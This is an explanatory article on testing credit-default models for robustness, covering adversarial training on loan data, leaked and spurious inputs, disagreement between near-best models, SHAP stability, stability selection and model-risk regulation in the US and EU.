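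*Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* links each borrower to the most similar ones, so a prediction also depends on those neighbours. It reports that adversarial training made these models considerably more stable under FGSM and PGD attacks without worsening their results on unaltered data.

### The cost on unaltered loans

These studies differ on how much protection adversarial training gives, but where the training worked, performance on unaltered loans fell little or not at all. Niewzwaag and colleagues' transformer and plain network each lost 0.004 of AUC after FGSM training, and their logistic regression lost 0.006. In *TabularBench*, TabTransformer lost 0.006 and RLN 0.003. Replacing rows lowered TabPFN's score by 0.002 and caused no measurable loss for TabICL, while Baviskar's network gained 0.008.

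Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can make the loss in performance on unaltered loans look even smaller. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy on these loans from 0.824 to 0.846. But the retrained model labelled only 14,156 of about 62,600 loans as defaults, compared with 17,383 before. Labelling fewer defaults helps accuracy because most loans are repaid, but the model missed about 920 more defaulters. Its AUC also fell slightly, meaning that it ranked loans by risk slightly less well.

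Adversarial training lowered accuracy much more on images, by over four percentage points on small photographs and about twelve on tissue slides in the experiments described earlier. One possible reason is that an opponent can alter every pixel but only some of a loan's inputs. *TabularBench*, for instance, treats as fixed 19 inputs that Lending Club controls, so a model can rely more on those. Another possible reason is that the ordinary credit models responded too steeply to the changeable inputs and gained almost no accuracy by doing so.

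What a lender should do depends on which of these explanations is right. If the weight has moved to fixed inputs, the lender should check that those inputs are sound, but if the model's response is too steep, it only needs a smoother model. Niewzwaag and colleagues and Djilani and colleagues report scores for whole models rather than reliance on each input, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

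## Can a model pass these tests and still rely on the wrong inputs?

A model can be stable under every small change to an application and still be useless to a lender. The simplest case is a leaked yes/no input. Suppose a column records whether the collections department ever contacted the borrower, and it is 1 for exactly the 20% of past borrowers who defaulted and 0 for the rest. The column's standard deviation is 0.4, so a 5% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. After rounding, a value changes only if the noise exceeds 0.5, which is 25 times its standard deviation, so the column stays the same in every noisy copy. Even a 50% budget would flip a given value in only 0.6% of copies.

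A model that used only this column would have a perfect AUC of 1 on past loans, and adding noise at scoring time would not change its predictions. Treating the column as a category doesn't help, because the pseudo-distance described earlier always puts the two values of a yes/no column 1 apart. The 20% budget in the Taiwan test allowed changes of only up to 0.6, which is too small to switch the column from one value to the other.

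A stronger penalty does no better, because it first removes the inputs most weakly linked to default, and the column from the lender's call records is perfectly linked to it. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because applicants can't edit those records. A tester would sensibly treat the column as fixed, and the retrained model could rely on it completely.

Leaked amounts can be just as robust to noise. On a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month, a borrower who repays in full pays about $11,960 in total, while one who stops halfway has paid about $5,980. An error of $500 in either figure would still leave them far apart. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that including total payments in the Lending Club data makes accuracies in the high 90% range possible. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) treats that column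 as a leak, along with others such as recoveries and the date of the last payment.

But some leaked inputs are fragile. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) checked public credit data sets for leaks and found one in a table of American small-business loans. Only 3.6% of borrowers defaulted when the loan's term in months was a multiple of 12, compared with 87.7% when it was not. This is probably because the term column records how long each loan actually lasted, and loans that ran to the end lasted a whole number of years.

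If the terms had a standard deviation of 80 months, 5% noise would turn about 90% of the multiples of 12 into other numbers, and the predictions would change sharply. A tester might respond by smoothing the model, but the right fix is to delete the column.

### How robust training can favour spurious inputs

A model that relies on spurious inputs can pass these tests for the same reason as one that relies on leaked inputs, and adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious inputs. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows this increase for a linear model. The paper divides the inputs into *core* inputs, which determine the outcome apart from random noise, and *spurious* inputs, which are correlated with the core inputs but add no information once those are known. With enough data, ordinary training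 gives the spurious inputs coefficients of zero.

Now let an opponent change each row within a budget of ε. As in the earlier formula for linear regression, the loss for one borrower becomes (|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖\*)², where β is the list of coefficients and ‖β‖\* is the dual norm. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their average absolute size is √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.80σ. Expanding the square and averaging over borrowers gives

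worst-case loss = (1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖β‖\*)²

Training can lower this loss by making the predictions more accurate, which reduces σ, or by reducing ‖β‖\*. Moving some weight from a core input to a correlated spurious one slightly reduces accuracy, but it may reduce ‖β‖\* by enough to lower the loss overall.

Whether a model can pass these tests and still rely on the wrong inputs depends on how the budget limits the opponent's changes to the inputs. An ℓ1 budget limits the total absolute change across all inputs, and its dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient. An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and its dual norm is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each input separately, and its dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

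Suppose a lender predicts repayment from stated income, which has a coefficient of 0.30. The data also include the lender's advertising spending in each applicant's district. The lender advertised mainly in well-paid districts, so this spending has a correlation of 0.8 with stated income, but it has no effect on repayment. Giving each input a coefficient of 0.15 instead lowers the variation they explain together only from 9.0% to 8.1%. The table shows how far an opponent with a budget of 0.2 can move a prediction.

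| Budget | Income alone (0.30) | Weight split (0.15 and 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: total change | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| ℓ2: straight-line distance | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| ℓ∞: each input separately | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| ℓ∞, advertising column multiplied by 3 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

Splitting the weight between two inputs reduces the damage under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, because the opponent has to share the budget between them. It makes no difference under an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the opponent change both inputs by the full amount. But if the advertising column has three times the scale, it needs a coefficient of only 0.05 to have the same effect on the prediction, so a change of 0.2 in it does a third of the damage.

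Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in a linear model with two core and three spurious inputs. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the spurious inputs' share of the squared coefficients grew with the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it grew only when the spurious inputs had a larger scale than the core ones. When the researchers randomly changed the links between spurious and core inputs, performance consistently fell more for models trained on all the inputs than for models trained on the core inputs alone.

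### The evidence from photographs

They also tested 20 adversarially trained image networks, ten with ℓ2 budgets and ten with ℓ∞ budgets. In one test they replaced each photograph's background with one from either the same class or a random class. The drop in accuracy from the same-class version to the random-class version measures reliance on backgrounds. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The larger of the two network designs lost 18.9% of its accuracy after the strongest ℓ2 training, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

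That network was also much less accurate on ordinary photographs (56.1% against 75.8%), so some of the difference may arise because it is a worse network overall. But another comparison suggests that this doesn't explain all of the difference. On photographs with blur and similar faults, which leave the link between object and background intact, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy fell roughly in line with their accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it fell further on photographs of household objects in unusual settings, which break that link.

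In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature by giving most training images from five classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a green one. They then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided the test images had the same tints. A model can therefore score well under attack by relying on a spurious feature.

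### When robust training helps instead

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. As a simpler substitute for adversarial training, they fitted a linear classifier, altered the training data in the direction that most damaged the classifier's performance, and fitted a second classifier to the altered data. They then tested both classifiers on unaltered data in which the spurious feature no longer indicated the class.

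The outcome depended on how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label in training and on how well each feature separated the two classes. With ℓ2 changes, the second classifier generally did worse. With ℓ∞ changes, it could do better when this correlation was only moderate. When the correlation was very strong, the classifier did better only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one.

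Suppose the two classes lie 2 units either side of the midpoint on the core feature and 0.5 units either side on the spurious one. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can move both classes 0.1 units closer to the midpoint on each feature. This reduces the core distance by 5% and the spurious distance by 20%, which may lead the second classifier to rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature has the wider gap, the same change favours that feature instead.

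Credit data may well fall into the unfavourable case. Lenders' legitimate inputs do not clearly separate defaulters from repayers, so a strong spurious input could easily predict default better than any of them, and a leaked one almost certainly would. Neither paper tested loans. Both assume that core and spurious features are in separate columns, and Wang and colleagues used only artificial data with two features.

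### What this means for a loan model

The previous sections recommended limiting each input's change to what an applicant could change. This is more realistic than an equal budget, but it makes the problem worse. An input that nobody can change is like one with an extremely large scale, because no budget is big enough to move it.

The lender in the earlier adversarial-training example predicts repayment from stated income and past payments, each with a coefficient of 0.30. Here, its data also include the advertising column. Applicants can misstate income by up to 0.2 standard deviations but can't change past payments or advertising. The table shows the two linear models, again assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve. In the table's last column, the lender has moved its campaign, and advertising is no longer correlated with income.

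| Model | Income | Past payments | Advertising | Variation explained, exact incomes | Worst-case incomes | Exact incomes, campaign moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 18.0% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 14.8% | 14.8% | 3.2% |

The adversarially trained model uses advertising instead of income. It appears to do very well in a robustness test because false incomes no longer affect it. It also does better than the model adversarially trained without the advertising column, which explained 11.3% of the variation under worst-case incomes. But once the campaign moves, the model that uses advertising explains less than a fifth as much variation as the ordinary model, and less than the ordinary model explains when every income is misstated in the worst way. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.8, income and advertising would each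 have a coefficient of about 0.10.

The same shift of weight is desirable when the fixed input is sound. If the third column were verified bank deposits, the lender would want weight to move to it from stated income. Adversarial training shifts the weight the same way in both cases, because verified deposits and the original third column are equally hard to change and equally well correlated with income.

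### The unexplained AUCs on a Lending Club file

A column can raise AUC a great deal even if it reveals only some outcomes. Suppose some of its values occur only among defaulters and others only among repayers, and that these values identify 40% of each group. Suppose also that the legitimate inputs rank the remaining borrowers with an AUC of 0.72. The model then misorders a defaulter and a repayer only when the column identifies neither, which is the case for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. It misorders 28% of those, or about 10% of all pairs, so its AUC is about 0.90.

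A column like this could explain the puzzlingly high AUCs in the previous section, around 0.90 on the popular file of 396,030 Lending Club loans. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (Nortey, Asante-Koranteng and colleagues, 2026) reports a best AUC of 0.80 on Lending Club loans, even with several tuned models combined. The most influential inputs in that study were the share of available credit in use, income and the debt-to-income ratio.

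The file's origin is one reason for caution. *Keras API Project Exercise*, a course notebook, warns that the file is a "special version" prepared for the exercise. The notebook's list of columns includes the applicant's state and the first three digits of the postcode, but omits the file's address column. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) removed that column because it had so many different values and introduced geographic bias.

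None of this proves that the addresses or the postcodes in them reveal who defaulted. Counting defaults by postcode would settle the question in a few minutes, and refitting the models without the address column would show how much of the AUC of about 0.90 depends on it. The slope-based attacks on this file couldn't have exposed such a leak because they left the postcode unchanged. Until these checks are done, the AUCs near 0.90 are a poor guide to what a lender could achieve.

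### Are models more fragile in bad times?

So far the links between inputs and default have changed while the model stayed the same. But lenders also refit their models as conditions change, and a model fitted during economic stress might be easier to attack than one fitted in a calm period. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tested this on Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015. Baviskar grouped the loans using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to fluctuate. The calm group had 166,027 loans from periods when the index was below 15, and the stressed group had 100,976 from periods when it was above 20.

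Baviskar fitted separate boosted trees to each group and attacked both models with PGD, allowing each input to change by up to 0.1. On 2,000 test loans per group, the attack lowered the calm model's AUC by 0.0446 and the stressed model's by 0.0877. The second drop is 1.97 times the first, a ratio Baviskar calls the risk amplification factor.

Other measures from the same experiment do not support this conclusion. Accuracy fell slightly more in the calm model (40.5 percentage points) than in the stressed one (38.2). Expected losses, the paper's estimate of financial harm, also rose more in the calm model (212.5% against 197.8%). The paper reports that the attack increased the share of missed defaulters more in the stressed model at two of three cut-offs, but its figures for missed defaulters don't fit its definitions. With a default rate of 17.4%, a lender that flags only the riskiest 10%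 of loans must miss at least 42% of defaulters, but the paper reports 2.9%.

A more serious problem is that both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack. Nobody can predict default perfectly from an application form, so a leaked input such as total payments is a much more likely explanation than the one Baviskar gives, which is that the sampled inputs easily separate the two classes. Baviskar also treats the score as a clean baseline for measuring the effect of attacks. The paper doesn't list its inputs. If there was a leak, the experiment measured how easily an attack can disrupt models that already have information about the outcome.

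The pattern is also hard to attribute to the economy, because the two models came from separate training runs on different numbers of loans. Baviskar writes that the pattern was consistent across multiple runs, but gives only one set of figures. Baviskar estimated the trees' slopes by changing each input by 0.0001, which usually leaves a tree's prediction unchanged, so the attack may have been much weaker than the worst case in either period. A better experiment would use only inputs known at the time of application, attack the same model on loans from both periods, and include several episodes of economic stress.

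The result illustrates how misleading a robustness score can be. After the attack, the stressed model still had an AUC of 0.912, far above the roughly 0.72 that *TabularBench* found for unaltered loans. A lender choosing the model with the best AUC under attack would have chosen this one.

### Checks that look beyond small changes

The best way to find leaks is to check whether the lender could have known each column's value when it scored the application. Liashkov and colleagues use this check, having previously used a statistical rule that dropped any column with an AUC above 0.95 on its own. On loans from Bondora, a European online lender, the old rule would have caught only one of the 31 columns recorded after the outcome. The other 30 were individually weaker but together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 legitimate columns.

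Their automatic checks also cover less obvious leaks. In one table they rejected, a score was missing exactly when the borrower had defaulted, so the leak was in the blanks, which a noise test doesn't alter. Another check flags any category that has at least 30 rows, a default rate of at least 90%, and at least half of all defaults. The last condition is probably too strict for postcodes. If four postcodes contained only defaulters, each with a tenth of all defaults, the check would miss them.

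Whether an input counts as leaked can depend on who is making the lending decision. An investor on Lending Club could see the interest rate before lending, but Lending Club set that rate after assessing the applicant. The 2018 study mentioned above counts both the rate and the grade as leaks, while *JevRisk* (2026) excludes them because they amount to a ready-made score.

If a lender is unsure about a date, it can score some old applications using only the values in its records on the day each applicant applied. In the opening example, the collections column would be 0 for everyone, and the model would give every applicant the same prediction.

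Removing an input and refitting the model shows how much accuracy depends on it, but related inputs need to be removed together, because removing them one at a time can miss a leak. If any one of the 31 Bondora columns were removed, the rest would almost certainly still predict default perfectly, so each would seem dispensable. Only removing all of them reveals the true AUC of 0.768. *JevRisk* gives a similar reason for dropping the monthly instalment along with the interest rate. A flexible model can, in effect, work out the interest rate from the loan's amount, term and instalment.

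Neither check would catch the advertising column, which the lender knew on the day of the application. An out-of-time test could catch it, but only if some of the later loans were made after the campaign moved. A lender that knows when its marketing, its application form or government support changed can choose test periods on either side of the change.

An out-of-time test usually misses leaks because the later loans are also old by the time anyone tests the model, so their leaked columns are already filled in. The test can also introduce a leak. Liashkov and colleagues point out that splitting loans by date isn't enough if the lender would not have known by the split date how the training loans ended.

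For example, another benchmark trains on Lending Club loans issued before 2016 and tests on those issued in 2016. Many three-year loans from 2014 and 2015 were still running when 2016 began, so their final outcomes weren't yet known. Keeping only loans that have since finished doesn't solve this, because the most recent training loans then include too many early defaults and early repayments. To imitate a decision made in January 2016, a lender using three-year loans should train only on those issued before 2013, although the older data makes the model more out of date.

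## Would another training run rely on the same inputs?

Each test so far covers one trained model, but a lender could usually have trained many others that predict about as well. Some of them may depend on different inputs, so a fragile input that one model relies on may hardly affect another's predictions.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that models with nearly identical overall performance make conflicting predictions for the same person. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) use a related term, *underspecification*, for when a training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently in use. They retrained image and medical models with new *random seeds*, the numbers that fix random choices such as a network's starting weights. Versions with almost the same ordinary test scores differed in stress tests.

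Suppose a lender's table contains stated income and average bank deposits. The two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with repayment. Model A uses only income and model B uses only deposits, and each refuses the 20% of applicants it scores as riskiest. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two models have the same AUC and make the same number of mistakes. Of 1,000 applicants, both models refuse 129, but each refuses another 71 whom the other approves, so 142 people receive opposite decisions.

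Raising stated income in a test would show that model A is fragile and would leave model B unaffected. A model that averaged the two inputs would predict only slightly better (its correlation with repayment would be 0.316), so the data give little reason to prefer any of the three models.

The accuracy of two models limits how often their decisions can conflict. When they disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one is wrong, so two models that are each wrong 20% of the time can disagree about at most 40% of people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes error as providing the "space" for disagreement. Default is hard to predict, so credit models have plenty of room to disagree.

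Two models can also make all the same decisions while relying on different inputs, so comparing decisions alone would not reveal the difference. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other relying on income and tax history.

### How often do near-best models disagree?

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measured disagreement between models on nine public data sets, including the Taiwan data. Automated software trained up to 20 models of several types on each data set, and Cavus kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best. On average, these models gave a different prediction from the best one for 6.2% of people in the larger class and 13.8% in the smaller class, usually the defaulters. Disagreement was close to zero for predictions made with more than 90%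 confidence, but reached 50% to 80% near the cut-off.

A 5% tolerance is generous. The best AUC on the Taiwan data was 0.777, so a model with an AUC of 0.738 would qualify, although the linear model scored 0.745 in the noise tests by Prakash and colleagues. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from worse models. But Cavus used a cut-off of 0.5, and many more applicants have predicted risks near 0.18, the cut-off in the earlier examples, than near 0.5. A real lender might therefore see more conflicting decisions.

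Cavus also adjusted each model's probabilities to match actual outcomes, using a method that doesn't change how the model ranks people by risk. Disagreement fell to 2.1% and 8.4%, so much of it had been about the level of risk rather than who was riskier. But the adjustment increased disagreement on two tables of about 1,000 rows, where the models were already well calibrated and there were few rows to base the adjustment on.

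*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the overlap between near-best models' predictions matters more than the number of such models, and that the models may disagree far less in practice than worst-case calculations suggest.

### The Bank of England's experiment

*Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023), a Bank of England working paper, compared neural networks trained on the same Taiwan clients. The networks used 144 combinations of four seeds, two numbers of passes through the data, three learning rates, three layer sizes and two optimisers (methods of adjusting the weights).

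They used SHAP to compare how much the networks relied on each input. For each input, SHAP averages the change in the prediction when that input becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.22. Knowing only a client's income lowers the prediction to 0.20, knowing only her late payments raises it to 0.30, and knowing both gives 0.26. Income changes the prediction by −0.02 if it comes first and −0.04 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.03. The value for late payments is +0.07, and the two values add up to the total change of 0.04.

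For each pair of networks, Kumar and colleagues measured the average gap between predictions and the average gap between SHAP values. They converted each gap into a similarity score, from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar. After allowing for differences in settings, the score was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for SHAP values. Changing the seed lowered the prediction score by 8.3 points and the SHAP score by 3.9 points.

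The paper concludes that the networks gave similar predictions but different explanations. These scores are weak evidence for that because each scale depends on its own most extreme pairs, so one network with very odd predictions would make the predictions of all the other pairs look similar.

Among networks with a test accuracy above 78%, the September repayment status ranked as the most important input in 34% and the least important in another 34%. But some of these networks may have learned very little, because predicting that every client will repay is right 77.9% of the time. The matching percentages may also mean that the ranking kept the sign of the SHAP values, which would put an influential input at the top when its average contribution was positive and at the bottom when it was negative.

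Logistic regression gave stable coefficients across fitting methods, as expected, because its training problem normally has a single best solution. Kumar and colleagues did not resample the clients. Resampling could still have changed the coefficients of near-duplicate bills considerably.

### Do explanations of boosted trees hold still?

Boosted trees were much steadier on the same data. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their seeds. The AUCs ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. The credit limit had the highest average absolute SHAP value in 96 models and the second highest in the other four.

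Inputs of middling importance changed rank much more. Lin and Wang had split each repayment status into yes/no columns, which gave 79 columns in total. The column for code 0 in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The journal version of the study measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every model ranks the inputs identically and 0 if there is no agreement. It was 0.93 for the top five columns and 0.34 for six middling ones. Splitting the inputs may explain some of this movement. SHAP values can be added together, so a tester could combine those for August's repayment-status columns before ranking the inputs.

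*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) gives a reason for the instability. At each split, a tree picks one of several correlated inputs, and later trees fit only the error that remains. An early choice can therefore give one input a lasting lead in the importance ranking. Retraining with a new seed can reverse the ranking with little change in accuracy, but averaging SHAP values over many varied models makes it more stable.

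The top input can be less stable than the credit limit in Taiwan. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a new seed changed the top input in 68% of 77 public data sets. In a credit model, income and the debt-to-income ratio could each come first about half the time. The paper proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. It suggests reporting such inputs as tied.

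*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) also changed the training data. It resampled four credit data sets to default rates between 1% and 30%, with 25 samples at each rate, and compared SHAP with LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of one applicant's row, scores them with the credit model, and fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original row. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

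Explanations were significantly less stable for models trained to minimise financial losses than for ordinary models, especially when defaults were rare. This is plausible because a few large loans can dominate training. Ballegeer and colleagues assume that a lender loses 75% of a defaulted loan, so missing a default costs $30,000 on a $40,000 loan but only $750 on a $1,000 loan. If only 1% of borrowers default, replacing a few large defaults in the training data could change the model considerably.

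Some of the variation can come from the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeatedly explained the same network's predictions on a public credit table, using a version of SHAP that relies on random sampling. The leading input differed in 32% to 43% of comparisons between SHAP runs, depending on the sampling method. A tester should therefore explain one model several times before attributing differences to retraining. Lin and Wang's results largely avoid this problem because their SHAP method for trees doesn't need random sampling.

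These studies measure an input's importance, not its fragility. Repeating the noise test on every retrained model would check fragility more directly. Suppose a tester refits a model 20 times on resampled borrowers and adds the same noise to stated income each time. If predicted risk typically moves by between 0.008 and 0.010 in every model, this data and training method regularly produce models that rely on exact incomes. If it typically moves by 0.001 in 12 models and 0.010 in the other eight, the lender could choose one of the 12 steadier models, provided it predicts as well as the others.

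### Counting how often each input is chosen

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, finds the inputs that a method chooses repeatedly. With lasso, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the borrowers.
2. Fit lasso at a range of penalty strengths and record which inputs have non-zero coefficients at each.
3. Repeat this with, say, 100 random halves.
4. For each input and penalty strength, calculate the share of halves in which lasso chose the input.
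5. Keep the inputs whose highest share is above a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The range has to exclude very weak penalties, because lasso then chooses nearly every input in every half. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a limit on the mistakes:

expected number of useless inputs kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of inputs, q is the average number chosen per half across the whole range, and π is the threshold. The proof assumes that all useless inputs are equally likely to be chosen and that the method does no worse than guessing. For a table with 6,000 inputs, like Revolut's, with 200 chosen per half and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is about eight, compared with the earlier estimate of 114 for selection against 50 random columns.

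Near-duplicate inputs need separate treatment because lasso may drop either one. Suppose a lender fits lasso to 100 halves of its data and gets these counts at a fairly strong penalty. Each input's selection share is also highest at that penalty.

| Input | Halves in which lasso chose it |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | 97 |
| September bill | 52 |
| August bill | 50 |
| At least one of the two bills | 98 |
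| Last digit of the application number | 6 |

Each bill falls below a threshold of 0.6, but lasso chose at least one of them in 98 halves and both in only four. Both bills are useful, and lasso can drop one only when the other is available. The tester should therefore count near-duplicates as a group.

An uneven count can also mislead. Suppose the table has 30,000 clients, the August and September bills have a correlation of 0.99, and the September bill's correlation with default is 0.001 higher. The September bill would then have the higher correlation with default in about 89% of random halves, and lasso would usually choose it first. The August bill would look unimportant although it predicts default almost as well. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also describe a version that randomly varies the penalty on each input, which gives near-duplicates more equal chances of being chosen.

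A high count shows only that lasso's choice is repeatable. A leaked input would probably be chosen in every half.

### Noisy outcomes and simple models

If many models are nearly equally good, some may be simple enough for a lender to check by hand. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, show why this is more likely when outcomes are noisy. Suppose chance flips each label with probability ρ, which is below one half. A model's share of wrong predictions then becomes

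noisy error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × original error

Label noise shrinks the differences in error between models, so a penalty on complexity has more effect. If each label is flipped with probability ρ and training adds a penalty of λ for each leaf of a decision tree, training on the noisy labels leads on average to the same tree as training on the original labels with a penalty of λ / (1 − 2ρ). Label noise thus acts as a penalty, much as noise in the inputs does.

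For example, suppose the penalty per leaf, λ, is 0.01 and each label is flipped with probability ρ = 0.2. With the original labels, an extra leaf that corrects the predictions for 1.3% of borrowers is worth its 1% penalty, so training keeps it. With the noisy labels, the same leaf seems to correct only 0.78%, so training leaves it out.

Boner and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, any tree that becomes near-best only because of the noise is simpler than the best tree for the original labels. Complex trees tend to drop out, so simple ones make up a larger share of the near-best set. On nine real lending and repeat-offending data sets, the near-best trees had fewer leaves when the researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels. In their tests, the best trees' accuracy on the original labels stayed very stable.

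Label noise also narrows the differences in how well inputs predict default. When half the borrowers default, flipping 20% of labels lowers one input's AUC from 0.80 to 0.68 and a weaker input's from 0.65 to 0.59, so the gap narrows from 0.15 to 0.09. More inputs can then produce a model that is nearly as good as the best one. A simple model is therefore more likely to be among the best, but the choice of inputs also becomes more arbitrary.

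Default depends partly on later events that no application form records, such as illness or job loss, so a lender has good reason to look for a simple model before accepting a complex one. Hoadley did this at Fair Isaac. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and added complexity did not improve performance.

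The theorem doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be good enough. It covers the share of wrong predictions, not AUC or log-loss, and assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. The lender still has to fit both kinds of model and compare them, since boosted trees ranked the Taiwan clients clearly better than the linear model did.

A simple model can also be fragile. If a decision tree splits only on whether stated income exceeds $60,000, an applicant who earns $58,000 but reports $64,000 moves into the safer group. The lender can at least see this weakness by reading the tree.

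## What should a lender do with the results?

Banks act on test results through *model validation*, a review of whether a model is fit for its purpose. Sudjianto and Zhang divide it into checks of the data and design, analysis of the model's performance, and monitoring once it is in use. They include noise tests in the performance analysis, and treat refitting the model on resampled borrowers or with new seeds as a check on the design. They also suggest changing something that should not matter, such as the format of the application data, and confirming that the prediction stays the same.

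They recommend comparing the model with both simpler and more complex ones. If boosted trees beat a scorecard by 0.002 of AUC, but realistic errors reverse twice as many of the trees' decisions as the scorecard's, the extra complexity is hard to justify. The choice is much less obvious when the lead is 0.033, as on the Taiwan data.

Sudjianto and Zhang give no pass mark for a noise test. No single figure would suit every lender, because the result depends on how much noise the tester adds, how spread out the model's predictions are and how many applicants are near the cut-off.

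A lender can set its own limit on how many decisions input errors may reverse. Suppose errors of the size found in its audits reverse 60 of 2,000 monthly decisions under the present model and 25 under a simpler one, but the simpler model approves ten more applicants who later default. The lender can weigh 35 fewer reversals against ten more defaults. It should choose the limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that its model meets.

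### What regulators require

On 17 April 2026, the American banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance that Sudjianto and Zhang worked under. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists tests banks may use, including out-of-time tests, comparisons of alternative methods and checks of data quality. It does not mention adding noise to inputs. Under the guidance, testing should be more rigorous for complex or important models, and each bank sets its own performance thresholds.

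Under the guidance, developers may test their own models, but objective experts should also challenge the results. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The guidance covers ordinary credit-default models, including those that use non-generative AI, and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

This guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

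The European Union has binding rules on robustness, but they are not yet in force for credit scoring, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as a high-risk use. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, it must also have protection against inputs designed to make it fail. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the method used to measure it. The article does not set a minimum score or specify a test.

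The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. A private lender whose model is already in use by then has to comply only if the lender later changes the model's design significantly. Rebuilding the model around different inputs might count as such a change.

Official technical standards could eventually make "appropriate" more precise, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the legal duties they cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

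### Responses to one fragile input

Suppose a lender uses income and its own record of a borrower's past payments to predict how much of a loan the borrower will repay. As in the earlier examples, all the variables are standardised, the two inputs are uncorrelated, and each has a coefficient of 0.30. The lender has always checked payslips, so the incomes in its past data are accurate. It now plans to stop checking, and expects new income figures to contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. It could also obtain applicants' average bank deposits, which have a correlation of 0.9 with income and add nothing to the prediction once true income is known.

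For each response, the table shows how much of the variation in repayment the model would explain if incomes stay exact and how much it would explain if the errors appear.

| Response | Exact incomes | Incomes with errors | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18.0% | 15.8% | – |
| Keep verifying income | 18.0% | 18.0% | Remaining errors, in a sample of payslips |
| Group incomes into four bands | 16.7% | 14.9% | Noise, for applicants near the edge of a band |
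| Constrain the direction | 18.0% | 15.8% | Size of the response to income |
| Penalise income more (coefficient 0.24) | 17.6% | 16.2% | Log-loss, and noise on inputs that gained weight |
| Add deposits and retrain with noisy incomes | 17.4% | 17.0% | Leaks, and noise on deposits |
| Replace income with deposits | 16.3% | 16.3% | Leaks, and noise on deposits |
| Remove income | 9.0% | 9.0% | Every test, on several refitted models |

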